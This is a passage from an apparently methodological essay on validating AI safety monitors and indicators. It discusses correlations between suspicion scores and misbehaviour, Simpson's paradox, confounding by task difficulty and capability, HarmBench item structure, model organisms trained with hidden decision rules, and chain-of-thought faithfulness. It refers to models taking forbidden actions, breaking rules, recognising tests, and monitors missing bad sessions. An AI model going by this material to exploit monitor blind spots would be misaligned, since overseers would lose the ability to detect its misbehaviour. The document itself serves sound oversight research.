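The formula also works in reverse, to estimate the correlation in a wide group from the correlation in a narrow one. This is reasonable if the lab will use the indicator on the wide group and has grounds to believe that the straight-line relationship holds across it. Often neither condition is met. Misbehaviour may level off among weak models that can't complete a harmful task, or jump when models become able to recognise a test. And if the lab is deciding which of several frontier models to release, it is comparing models within a narrow group,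 so the narrow correlation applies.

Correcting for both measurement noise and a narrow range of models can make a weak correlation look strong. For example, if the observed correlation among 20 frontier models is 0.38, correcting for noise raises it to 0.60, and then adjusting for a sample with half the normal spread raises it to 0.83. But the confidence interval around the original 0.38 includes zero, and the corrections don't make the lab's forecasts any more accurate.

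## Should the correlation be computed across models, tasks or single runs?

Each of the lab's 20 models has run thousands of sessions, and a monitor has given every session a suspicion score. The lab could calculate a correlation across the 20 models, using each model's average score and misbehaviour rate. It could also calculate one across the tasks that a single model performed, or across single sessions. These correlations can differ in size and even in sign, although all are correctly calculated from the same data. The level of aggregation is the unit that supplies one data point, and the right level depends on the decision that the indicator will inform.

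| Decision | One data point | What the indicator has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Which model to release | A model | Which models misbehave more |
| Whether to ship an update | An update | Whether misbehaviour rises or falls |
| Which tasks need human approval | A task | Where a given model misbehaves |
| When to stop a session | A session | Which of a given model's sessions go wrong |

An alarm has to identify the bad sessions of a model the lab has already chosen, so its ability to tell that model apart from others is irrelevant. A score used for release decisions has to compare whole models, which it can do without identifying the bad sessions of any one of them.

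A correlation across updates is easy to confuse with one across releases. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that a team can skip the live experiment on a change only if past changes in the test score have predicted past changes in the outcome. Agreement between an automated judge and people on single answers doesn't show this, and neither does a correct ranking of different models. Schultzberg also proves that a score can fully account for the outcome among the users within every experiment and still fail to predict whether the next change will help or harm. Roughly, this can happen when the outcome rises with the score in some experiments and falls with it in others. In 183 past experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive, changes in the score were only weakly related to changes in the outcome, even though both were measured precisely, and Schultzberg's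 decision rule called for a live test in all 183 cases.

### Nine sessions with two answers

In these invented data, three models have worked three sessions each.

| Model | Suspicion scores | Forbidden actions | Averages | Correlation within the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 30 | 3, 2, 1 | 20 and 2 | −1 |
| B | 40, 50, 60 | 6, 5, 4 | 50 and 5 | −1 |
| C | 70, 80, 90 | 9, 8, 7 | 80 and 8 | −1 |

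Pooling the nine sessions gives a correlation of +0.8, and the three pairs of averages correlate perfectly. A lab that wants to release the best-behaved model should trust the monitor and pick A. But if it deploys C with an alarm set at 85, the alarm will stop the session with seven forbidden actions and miss the one with nine. This could happen if the monitor reacts to talk about rules. Models that break rules often may also discuss them often, while any one model behaves better in the sessions where it stops to discuss them.

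The reversal is called Simpson's paradox, after the statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. It involves no logical contradiction, and Simpson himself did not consider it a paradox (*When Numbers Mislead Us*, 2025). *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) lists milder variants, including one in which the pooled data show an association that none of the groups has. An alarm validated on such data would be useless within each group rather than pointing the wrong way, but the pooled correlation would look just as good.

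Pooling results across models has reversed the sign of a correlation in real data on language models. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tests whether the similarity of two African languages inside a model predicts how well the model transfers a skill from one to the other. For the task of finding names in text, one similarity measure had a correlation of −0.18 with transfer across 396 results pooled from three models, but correlations of +0.60, +0.37 and +0.51 within the individual models. The pooled correlation was negative because the model with the highest average similarity was also the worst at the task.

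Pooling can also hide harm. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The pooled results showed no such effect, but separate results for ambiguous and clear contexts showed significant deterioration in the ambiguous ones for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

### States and people

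Sociologists ran into the problem much earlier, because they often had figures for regions but not for individuals. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) used the 1930 US census, which had both. Among 97 million people aged ten and over, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203. Across the 48 states, the correlation between the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate was 0.773. Across the Census Bureau's nine larger divisions, it was 0.946.

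For immigrants, even the sign of the correlation changed. About 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3% of those born in the United States, so among individuals, being foreign-born correlated positively with illiteracy (0.118). The correlation was negative across states (−0.526) and divisions (−0.619) because places with many immigrants had low illiteracy overall. Inferring from the state figures that immigrants were more literate would be an example of what later writers called the ecological fallacy, which is drawing conclusions about individuals from correlations between groups.

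Robinson derived an equation that links the levels. Solved for the pooled correlation, it reads

$$r_{\text{pooled}}=\eta_x\eta_y\,r_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{1-\eta_x^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_y^2}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

where $\eta_x^2$ is the share of the indicator's variance that lies between groups, and $\eta_y^2$ is the same share for the criterion. In the nine sessions, 90% of the variance in both quantities lies between models, so the pooled correlation is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

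Real sessions probably vary much more within a model. Suppose only 10% of the variance in each quantity lies between models, and the two quantities correlate at 0.9 across model averages but at 0.1 across sessions of the same model. The correlation across all sessions is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The lab could truthfully report 0.9, 0.18 or 0.1 from the same records. The pooled correlation of 0.91 in OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour should be checked in the same way before anyone applies it to a narrower decision.

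Robinson concluded that correlations between groups cannot stand in for correlations between individuals. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes how some epidemiologists took this too far and came to believe that associations among individuals are inherently closer to the truth. A lab with the same belief would discard an indicator that ranks models very well because of the 0.18 or the 0.1.

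### Fifteen languages in one correlation

The clearest recent demonstration with measurements from inside a model is Ogunade (2026), *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*. It tests whether such measurements can show which questions a system should pass from a small language model to a larger one. The criterion was therefore the benefit of using the larger model rather than a failure, but a safety probe raises the same statistical problem. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 9,000 test examples, 600 in each of 15 African languages.

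A language model represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of numbers that gives a direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Ogunade computed statistics on these vectors, including angular dispersion, which measures how widely an example's vectors fan out, and effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions they occupy. Ogunade measured the benefit of switching to the larger model as the increase in the probability given to the correct answer.

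| Statistic | Share of variance between languages | Pooled correlation | Correlation within languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angular dispersion (layer 8) | 76% | +0.296 | +0.061 |
| Effective rank (layer 12) | 4% | −0.009 | −0.127 |

A researcher who screened these statistics by their pooled correlations would keep angular dispersion and discard effective rank, even though effective rank has the stronger relationship within languages. Angular dispersion mostly reflects which language an example is in, and because some languages benefit more from the larger model than others, this is enough to produce a correlation of almost 0.3.

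To get the figures in the last column, Ogunade first computed a separate rank correlation in each language, after removing the effects of the small model's confidence, the length of the text and how finely the software had split its words. The next step was to convert the 15 correlations to Fisher's *z* and average them, giving each language a weight of *n* − *k* − 3, where *n* is its number of examples and *k* the number of factors removed:

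$$\bar z=\frac{\sum_j (n_j-k-3)\,z_j}{\sum_j (n_j-k-3)},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j (n_j-k-3)}}$$

The average is then converted back to a correlation. No step compares an example in Zulu with one in Amharic, so differences between language averages cannot affect the result. Each language has a weight of 600 − 3 − 3 = 594, and the standard error is 1/√8,910, or 0.0106. The 95% interval for effective rank is −0.147 to −0.106.

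That interval is probably too narrow. The 15 test sets are translations of the same items, so the examples aren't fully independent. The formula also assumes that all languages share one underlying correlation, but the estimates had the same sign in only 12 of the 15. The interval therefore describes the average for these languages better than it predicts the result for a sixteenth. The choice of unit also mattered when Ogunade compared the accuracy of two models in the same study. Resampling single examples, Ogunade found that one model seemed better by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points. Resampling languages first widened the range to between −3.5 and +8.3, so it was no longer clear which model was better.

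A lab can use the same method on its monitor, with models in place of languages. The within-model correlation is undefined for a model that never misbehaved, so only models that sometimes misbehaved contribute to the average.

There seems to be no substitute for computing both correlations. Ogunade tested whether the share of variance between languages predicts how badly pooling will mislead. The share was a strong predictor for statistics from one model (a correlation of 0.92) but a very weak one for statistics from the two others (0.13 each). Ogunade still recommends reporting it, so that readers can see how much of a pooled correlation the groups could account for.

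Even at the right level, the correlation had little practical use. At −0.127, it accounts for less than 2% of the variance. Effective rank also failed to predict whether the larger model would correct the small model's wrong answer, which a system choosing between the two models needs to know. In the 11 languages where the small model did better than chance, using the larger model for every example gave 57.7% accuracy. Using the best combination of signals to choose 60% of the examples for the larger model gave 54.5%, while perfect choices would have given 68.8%.

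### What a few bad translation systems can do

Machine translation researchers have argued for years about the level at which to compute correlations, because they evaluate their systems with automatic metrics and need to know how closely those metrics agree with human judgments. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared metrics every year since 2007. For a long time, its main result was the correlation across translation systems between each system's average metric score and its average human rating. The leading metrics often reached 0.9 or more.

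Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, showed that a couple of very poor systems could account for much of this. Almost any metric gives a terrible translation system a low score, so including one can raise the metric's correlation with human ratings. The 2019 comparison had 22 systems for English to German, two of them far worse than the rest. A metric called YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings across all 22 systems, but −0.01 without those two. The correlation for BLEU, a popular metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human one, fell from 0.97 to 0.81.

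To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues measured how far each system's human rating *s* lay from the median, since outliers distort the mean and standard deviation themselves:

$$z=\frac{s-\text{median}(s)}{1.483\times\text{median}\,|s-\text{median}(s)|}$$

One study of machine translation metrics removed systems whose human ratings had a *z* beyond ±2.5. It ignored metric scores when identifying outliers because an unusual combination of rating and metric score may reflect a real error by the metric, which a validation study ought to count. Removing outliers can still hide such errors. For English to Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to a poor system, and its correlation with human ratings was −0.77 with that system included and 0.13 without it. A lab with one notorious model should therefore report the correlation both with and without that model.

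The organisers of the 2019 comparison also noticed that correlations sometimes vanished among the best four systems, and worried that metrics fail on good translations. Mathur and colleagues found similar swings in groups of four at other quality levels. For German to English, BLEU correlated perfectly with human judgements on the systems ranked second to fifth, but had a correlation of −1 on the top four. Range restriction contributes to these swings, but four systems are too few to give a reliable correlation.

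Mathur and colleagues then examined the decision researchers actually make, whether one system is better than another. When two systems' BLEU scores had a statistically significant difference of up to three points, their human ratings did not differ significantly in more than half the cases. For BLEU differences of three to five points, the ratings did not differ significantly in about a quarter of cases. A metric with a correlation above 0.9 across systems could still be a poor basis for accepting a small improvement.

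The best metrics for judging whole translation systems may not be the best for judging single passages. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1 ranked first on systems but 18th on passages. YiSi-1, an older metric that compares a translation with a human one, ranked fourth on systems and first on passages. Agreement with human judges also looked weaker on passages, where even YiSi-1 matched the human verdict on only about 56% of pairs of translations, counting ties. GPT-4.1 scored 0.85 on systems, but on a different measure, so the gap is only indicative. The change in ranking still shows that success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the other.

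*Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) traces the field's later move from Pearson's correlation to pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of systems that a metric ranks in the same order as people do. WMT now uses a refinement called soft pairwise accuracy, which also measures whether each difference is about as certain from the metric's scores as from the human ratings. With 20 models, a safety lab could check 190 pairs this way, but the pairs overlap, so they don't count as 190 independent cases.

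For single passages, Lavie and colleagues compared translations only with other translations of the same text. Otherwise a metric could score well just by detecting which texts are hard to translate. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) similarly computes a rank correlation within each spoken source passage, then averages over passages. WMT (2026) again judges metrics on both passages and whole systems. Lavie and colleagues also included a handicapped metric that is given the source text but not the translation. If it ranked highly, the test would be at fault. A lab that wants an alarm could similarly compare sessions in which the same model did the same task, and add a dummy monitor that is given only the task description.

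### What an average score hides

A benchmark score is itself an average over items, so the same problem can arise inside the indicator. The most thorough examination of this for a safety test is the HarmBench audit by Stewart and colleagues. They hid a fifth of the results of 81 models on 398 items and predicted them from the rest by estimating each model's abilities and each item's difficulty. Estimating several abilities per model predicted the hidden results better than estimating one.

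Of the items, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 place the request in a longer scenario, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. Abilities on the first two types correlated at 0.785, so models that refuse one kind usually refuse the other. Ability on the copyright items correlated with those two at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it has memorised it. The copyright items also explain much of the benefit they found from using separate abilities. Without those items, the error was 0.293 with one ability and 0.278 with separate abilities for direct requests and scenarios, though this small improvement appeared in all five random splits.

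Suppose one model passes 85% of the 298 harmful requests and 10% of the copyright items, while another passes 55% and 99%. Both pass 263 items and score 66%, close to the average of 67% for the 81 models. If the lab fears that a model will help someone build a weapon, the second model is much more worrying, and a correlation based on the total score will understate what the harmful requests alone could predict.

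The total score can also create apparent differences between developers. OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall ability passed 13 items at significantly different rates. When Stewart and colleagues matched the models separately on each type of item, only one item still showed a significant difference. They caution that the matching relies on the same items it is meant to check, so it may have hidden some real differences between the developers. Two language models did all the grading, and HarmBench's original grader might have produced a different pattern.

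The HELM Safety leaderboard then averages HarmBench with four other datasets. Three of them, SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest, are saturated, which means nearly every model passes nearly every item. If two models tie on the other four datasets and differ by 20 points on HarmBench, their overall scores differ by only four points. A saturated dataset can still be a good test of weaker models, but the few models that fail it are outliers, so its correlation with any criterion is liable to depend on them, as YiSi-2's did.

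An average can mislead even when its parts are closely related. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) analyzes a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions, 78% of them from outside science and mathematics. Abilities on the two parts correlated at 0.965 across 1,000 models, yet picking the 50 best models by total score would have missed about 22% of the 50 best at science and mathematics. Because the questions are grouped into 57 subjects, Paquin and Jain put the effective sample size for studying what makes questions difficult closer to 57 than to 14,042.

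The lab can avoid this by correlating its criterion with each part of a benchmark separately. It then has to count each part as an additional test when it corrects for multiple testing, and a score based on 99 items will usually be less reliable than one based on 398.

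## Does the indicator only track how hard the task is?

Suppose the lab gives one of its models 200 tasks, runs each task many times, and finds that the monitor's average suspicion score on a task correlates at 0.5 with how often the model breaks a rule on that task. The monitor may be detecting something about rule-breaking, or it may only be giving high scores to long, messy transcripts. A model that gets stuck on a hard task writes more, backtracks more and has more chances to try a forbidden shortcut, so the scores would correlate with rule-breaking in either case.

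Difficulty is then a confounder, a third factor that moves both the indicator and the criterion. It affects much of what researchers can measure. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong answers were longer than correct ones for nearly every model. Activations carry information about difficulty too. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained probes on one model's activations to predict whether a different model would answer correctly. These probes did as well as probes on the second model's own activations on mathematics questions, and on factual questions for two of the three models. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so a probe can predict one model's errors by detecting questions that are hard for all of them. When the researchers kept only the questions on which the models disagreed, probes on a model's own activations did modestly better on factual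 questions and no better on mathematics.

A factor can confound the correlation between an indicator and an outcome only if it affects both. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), 27% of the shortest fifth of one model's responses contained hallucinations (false or unsupported statements), compared with 85% of the longest fifth. But the uncertainty scores did not consistently depend on length, so length could not explain why they predicted hallucinations.

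### Partial correlation

If the lab has a measure of difficulty, it can fit one straight line that predicts the suspicion score from difficulty and another that predicts the misbehaviour rate from difficulty. The correlation between what the two lines fail to predict is the partial correlation. With *x* for the indicator, *y* for the criterion and *z* for difficulty, it equals

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

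If suspicion and misbehaviour each correlate at 0.7 with difficulty, difficulty alone would produce a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 between them, almost all of the observed 0.5. The partial correlation, controlling for difficulty, would be 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02. With 200 independent tasks, its 95% interval would run from about −0.12 to 0.16. If the raw correlation had been 0.7, the partial correlation would have been 0.41.

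A correlation can persist after controlling for a third factor. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tests whether a confidence score taken from the first token (word or piece of a word) of an answer merely tracks the answer's length. For Llama's answers, controlling for whether the answer was right shrank the correlation between confidence and length from −0.16 to −0.02 on one set of questions, PopQA, but only from −0.23 to −0.18 on another, TriviaQA, where some dependence on length remained.

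### Capable models with easy secrets

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) shows how convincing a confounded correlation can look. The study used model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw or hidden behaviour so that they can test methods of finding it. This training can damage a model's other abilities, and the study examined whether that damage affects how well auditors recover the hidden behaviour.

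One part of the study used 80 organisms from a public collection called Pando, all made from the small model Gemma 2 2B. Each advises for or against buying a car according to a hidden decision tree, which checks attributes such as price and brand. The trees are one to four levels deep, with 20 organisms at each depth. In an audit, a language model is given ten of the organism's decisions and the output of an interpretability tool, and writes the rule it infers. A second language model applies that rule to 90 more cars, and its accuracy is the recovery score. The study compared nine methods. Eight used a language-model auditor, and the ninth copied the organism's decision on the most similar car.

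For all eight language-model auditors, recovery was better on more capable organisms. Even after adjustment for tree depth, recovery correlated at 0.26 to 0.42 with two measures of capability, the knowledge test MMLU and the chat test MT-Bench. But one auditor had no interpretability tool and saw only the ten decisions, all faithful to the hidden rule, so the organism's chat ability could not have affected its work. Its recovery scores correlated with capability as strongly as the others' did.

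Wang, Bau and Wallace suspected that the rules themselves affected recovery. The answers at the ends of each tree's branches were random, so some checks make no difference to the outcome. One three-level tree reduces to "buy if the car is used", and all nine methods recovered it perfectly. Another depends on brand, seats and price together, and average recovery was 0.63. To measure how complex each tree effectively was, they calculated the highest accuracy that any single-attribute rule could reach. This averaged 100% for one-level trees and 71% for four-level trees, but varied widely among trees of the same depth.

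Simpler rules were easier to recover (correlations of 0.46 to 0.78 across the nine methods) and were also associated with higher capability (0.36 for MMLU and 0.34 for MT-Bench), probably because the training needed to install a simple rule does less damage. Controlling for effective complexity moved all the correlations between capability and recovery towards zero, and none survived correction for multiple tests. Multiplying the reported correlations suggests that complexity alone would create a correlation of 0.20 to 0.28 between capability and recovery for the language-model auditors, which is most of the raw figure but not necessarily all of it. The paper also acknowledges that the best single-attribute accuracy is an imperfect measure of complexity.

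They also made a paired comparison. For each of the 80 rules, they trained a second organism from the same base model with a gentler method, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then tested whether the *change* in an organism's capability and naturalness predicted the *change* in its recovery score. Suppose the score *s* of organism *j* with rule *i* depends on its capability *c*, on everything fixed about the rule, *d*, and on noise *e*, so that $s_{ij}=a\,c_{ij}+d_i+e_{ij}$. Subtracting one member of a pair from the other gives

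$$s_{i2}-s_{i1}=a\,(c_{i2}-c_{i1})+(e_{i2}-e_{i1})$$

The paired design removes the term for the rule, including any aspect of the rule's complexity that nobody has thought to measure. It is therefore stronger than a partial correlation, which removes only the part of complexity that the chosen measure captures.

In the paired data, a link remained for the logit lens, which translates activations in the middle of a model into the words they point towards. Changes in four scores (MMLU, MT-Bench, and the naturalness of the organism's written reasoning and of its activations) explained 25% of the variance in the change in the logit lens's recovery, beyond what tree depth explained (ΔR² = 0.25). Organisms that regained more capability became easier to read with the logit lens. Circuit tracing, which maps how a model's internal features influence each other, had a ΔR² of 0.16, but leaving out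 a single organism could make the result non-significant. The other seven methods showed no link that remained significant after correction. For the auditor without a tool, ΔR² was 0.01, as expected if the design works.

The subtraction only removes effects of the rule that are the same for both organisms. Complex rules might also change how much the retraining alters capability and recovery. Thirteen of the 20 four-level rules needed special training settings, while none of the one-level rules did. The regression controlled for depth, but not for differences in effective complexity between rules of the same depth. The near-zero result for the auditor without a tool makes rule complexity a less likely explanation for the logit lens result, but doesn't exclude it.

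These results do not cover the study's other model organisms. Among 19 organisms from the Model Organism Lottery, capability as measured by MMLU correlated at 0.76 with how much the logit lens revealed, but most of that correlation came from differences between training methods. Among 163 organisms with biases in medical reasoning, the correlation was positive for some biases and negative for others.

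### Long answers and wrong answers

Researchers usually judge error detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Answer length alone can score well. When AI models interpreted chest X-rays in *HalluCXR* (2026), it predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence, the type of question and the kind of case raised the AUROC only to 0.858.

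Length can also affect the labels. Many studies label an answer correct if it shares enough words with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and a model replies "The capital of France is Paris", only one word in six matches. The answer's ROUGE-L F1, a common overlap score, is 0.29. Some studies use a cut-off of 0.3, so they would count this correct answer as a hallucination. Some uncertainty scores also penalise length. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls with every extra token. The score and the label then correlate because both penalise long answers, whether or not those answers are wrong.

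Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested eight uncertainty methods with different ways of deciding which answers were correct. Detectors that used only answer length looked competitive when the labels came from word overlap, but ranked last when a language model judged the answers. Unlike random noise, labelling errors that depend on length favour some methods over others, so they can change which detector ranks first.

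*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports large drops in AUROC after the same change of labels. When used to detect Mistral's errors on a set of Google search questions, perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer's words are under the model, fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of repeated answers, fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729. For Llama on TriviaQA, perplexity rose from 0.733 to 0.789. Word overlap also fails for reasons unrelated to length, such as paraphrase, so we can't attribute the whole drop to length.

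A direct test is to compare answers of the same length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026) studied models that answer questions from retrieved documents, and matched faithful and hallucinated answers by word count. Length then had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53, while perplexity still reached 0.81 to 0.91 for all four models on both datasets, so length did not explain perplexity's success. However, a model had created the hallucinations by inserting one unsupported detail into each answer. On 875 answers that people had labelled in another dataset, perplexity's AUROC averaged only 0.584.

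### Two runs of the same task

The most direct way to hold difficulty constant is to run the same model on the same task several times and compare the failures with the successes. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores differences between runs of the same task and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. Of the 100 pairs of a failure and a success, it ranks 81 correctly, one wrongly and 18 as ties, which count half. The ties are all the pairs from the same task, so within each task the predictor's AUROC is 0.5.

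As the number of tasks grows, same-task pairs become a tiny share of the pairs used to compute a pooled AUROC. In a dataset of 500 tasks with ten attempts each, they made up about 0.07% of all pairs. A pooled AUROC therefore measures almost entirely how well the indicator tells one task from another.

Several signals look much weaker in same-task comparisons. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, rebuilt a published type of probe that uses a model's first four tokens to predict whether it will solve a math problem. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested confidence scores on five models. The last row gives the figures for their best-performing score, the gap between the model's first and twentieth choices of token.

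| Signal | AUROC, all pairs | AUROC, same task |
|---|---|---|
| Task's failure rate, ignoring the run (Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues) | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 5 turns of Llama agents' runs (same study) | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 20 turns of Llama agents' runs (same study) | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| First 2 to 20 turns of a Qwen agent's runs (same study) | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Activations after four tokens (Bulut) | 0.849 | 0.496 |
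| Confidence over the whole answer (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.799 | 0.583 |

Part of the gap arises because the two columns don't always cover the same tasks. Only tasks with both successes and failures can supply same-task pairs. When Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with both successes and failures, a separate measure of how well confidence ranks questions by difficulty fell from 0.740 to 0.666. A same-task average can also hide a strong signal on a few tasks. Bulut later found that activations separated successful from failed attempts on three of 22 problems, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. On two of the three, the failed attempts were far shorter than the successful ones.

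Some detectors hold up better when right and wrong answers to the same question are compared. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe scored 0.740 on 73 such pairs, while token probabilities and features of the question did hardly better than chance. But a simple classifier given the same stretch of text did as well as the probe. In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026), one detector's performance dropped noticeably more than that of two others in same-question comparisons on TruthfulQA, while all three dropped little on another dataset.

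### Choosing a control

Comparing runs of the same task requires no measure of difficulty, but it only works for tasks where some runs go wrong and others don't. In the datasets of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, 22% to 41% of model-task combinations had such mixed results. If a model takes a forbidden action once in 1,000 runs, ten attempts per task will give a mixed result on only about one task in 100. The comparison also doesn't control for anything that differs between runs, such as their length.

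Regression, of which partial correlation is the simplest form, uses every task, including those with only one attempt. Its weakness is that it assumes a shape for the relationship between difficulty and misbehaviour. If misbehaviour is flat over most tasks and jumps on the hardest ones, fitting a straight line won't remove all of the effect of difficulty.

One way to check is to stratify tasks by difficulty and test the indicator within each level. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compares how well a probe and a language-model judge detect mathematical errors, using three models and five difficulty levels. The probe had the higher AUROC in all 15 combinations of model and level, by between 0.021 and 0.188, so its advantage was not confined to easy problems. But problems within a level still differ in difficulty, and the levels came from the dataset's own labels.

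Such labels can be rough. On one benchmark that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, failure rates rose across the designers' three difficulty levels, from 31% to 71% to 96%, but tasks within a level could still vary widely in difficulty. Difficulty can also be estimated from the failure rate in other runs or among other models. Item response theory refines this by estimating task difficulty *b* and model ability θ together, as in the HarmBench audit, so that a task doesn't look hard merely because weak models attempted it. In the theory's simplest form, the probability of success is $1/(1+e^{-(\theta-b)})$.

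A model's own rating of how hard a task is can be wrong. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 economics problems with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, but on average the models rated the problems that included it as easier. A lab that used these ratings to control for difficulty would adjust in the wrong direction.

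Even random error in the difficulty estimate leaves some of the confounding in place. If the estimate has reliability *R*, its correlations with suspicion and misbehaviour shrink by a factor of √*R*, and the formula subtracts too little. In the example with correlations of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7, the partial correlation should be 0.02. With a reliability of 0.8 it is 0.18, and with 0.5 it is 0.34. Suppose the lab estimates difficulty from other models' failures, and the true failure rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Two runs per task then give a reliability of 0.5, and eight runs give 0.8. Testing more tasks doesn't remove the error. With 200 tasks and a reliability of 0.5, the interval around the spurious 0.34 runs from 0.21 to 0.46. In the Pando study, tree depth was an imperfect control of this kind, and the correlations that remained after controlling for it looked real.

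### When difficulty is part of the signal

Controlling for difficulty can also make a useful indicator look worthless. Suppose a model tends to lose track of long instructions, which makes many tasks hard for it, and it breaks rules when it struggles. An indicator of this flaw might correlate at 0.7 with the difficulty the model experiences, which correlates at 0.7 with rule-breaking. If the flaw leads to rule-breaking only through difficulty, the raw correlation between the indicator and rule-breaking is 0.49, and the partial correlation controlling for difficulty is zero, even though the indicator measures the root cause. These numbers are almost the same as in the confounded case, so they can't show whether difficulty raised the indicator or the flaw created the difficulty.

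Estimating difficulty from other models' failure rates helps here, because a flaw peculiar to one model will not raise those rates, though a flaw that all the models share still will. Matching on answer length raises the same problem. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* links very long answers to failures such as repetitive loops. If the failure made the answer long, matching on length discards the cases that a detector should find easiest.

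A monitor that only tracks difficulty may still help the lab decide which tasks need human approval, but not when to stop a session. Zhou and colleagues used confidence early in an answer, which mostly reflects how hard the question is, to decide how many answers to generate. This used 82% fewer tokens than generating 256 answers to every question and lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that, on a fixed budget, choosing tasks by their expected difficulty and cost solved more of them than stopping runs that looked likely to fail. However, such a monitor will miss a model that misbehaves on easy tasks.

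## Does the indicator only track how capable the model is?

Comparing runs of the same task removes differences in difficulty, but a lab that compares 20 models must also account for differences in ability. Weak models may lose track of long instructions in the lab's test scenarios, and they may also delete files by accident in real use. If capability correlates at −0.8 with both the lab's score and the misbehaviour rate, capability alone produces a correlation of 0.64 between them. Controlling for capability would then reduce the correlation from 0.7 to 0.17, and the lab could have made nearly the same forecast from a general knowledge test.

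### What a test should and should not agree with

Psychologists use two kinds of evidence to check what a test measures. Convergent evidence shows that the test agrees with other tests of the same thing, and discriminant evidence shows that it agrees less with tests of different things. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske combined the two in a design called the multitrait-multimethod matrix, in which researchers measure every trait by every method and correlate all the results.

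Suppose the lab measures rule-following and general knowledge, each with a multiple-choice test and with written answers that a language model grades. It might find these correlations across its models:

| Pair of tests | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Rule-following by multiple choice and by written answers | 0.3 |
| Rule-following and knowledge, both by multiple choice | 0.6 |
| Rule-following by multiple choice, knowledge by written answers | 0.2 |

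The two rule-following tests should agree more closely than any other pair. Instead, the two multiple-choice tests agree most closely, which suggests that the format matters more than the subject. Similarity that comes from how tests measure rather than what they measure is called a method effect. The biased judge that graded both of the lab's measurements produced an extreme method effect. If the lab had used only one test of each trait, it would have seen nothing wrong.

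### Reasoning that doesn't change the answer

Measures of faithful reasoning show how an indicator can fail a discriminant check. Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Developers would like to read it for signs of trouble, but this only helps if the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer.

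Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, interfered with the reasoning to see whether the answer changed. They cut it short, for instance, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on the text. To compare models of many sizes cheaply, they then used a shortcut, which was to count how often a model gave the same answer with and without any written reasoning:

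$$U=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[a_0(x)=a_c(x)\big]$$

Here *D* is the set of questions, $a_0(x)$ is the answer to question *x* without reasoning, $a_c(x)$ is the answer with it, and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers match. A high *U* means low faithfulness. The shortcut agreed well with the fuller tests, but this is limited convergent evidence because all of them check whether the answer depends on the reasoning text.

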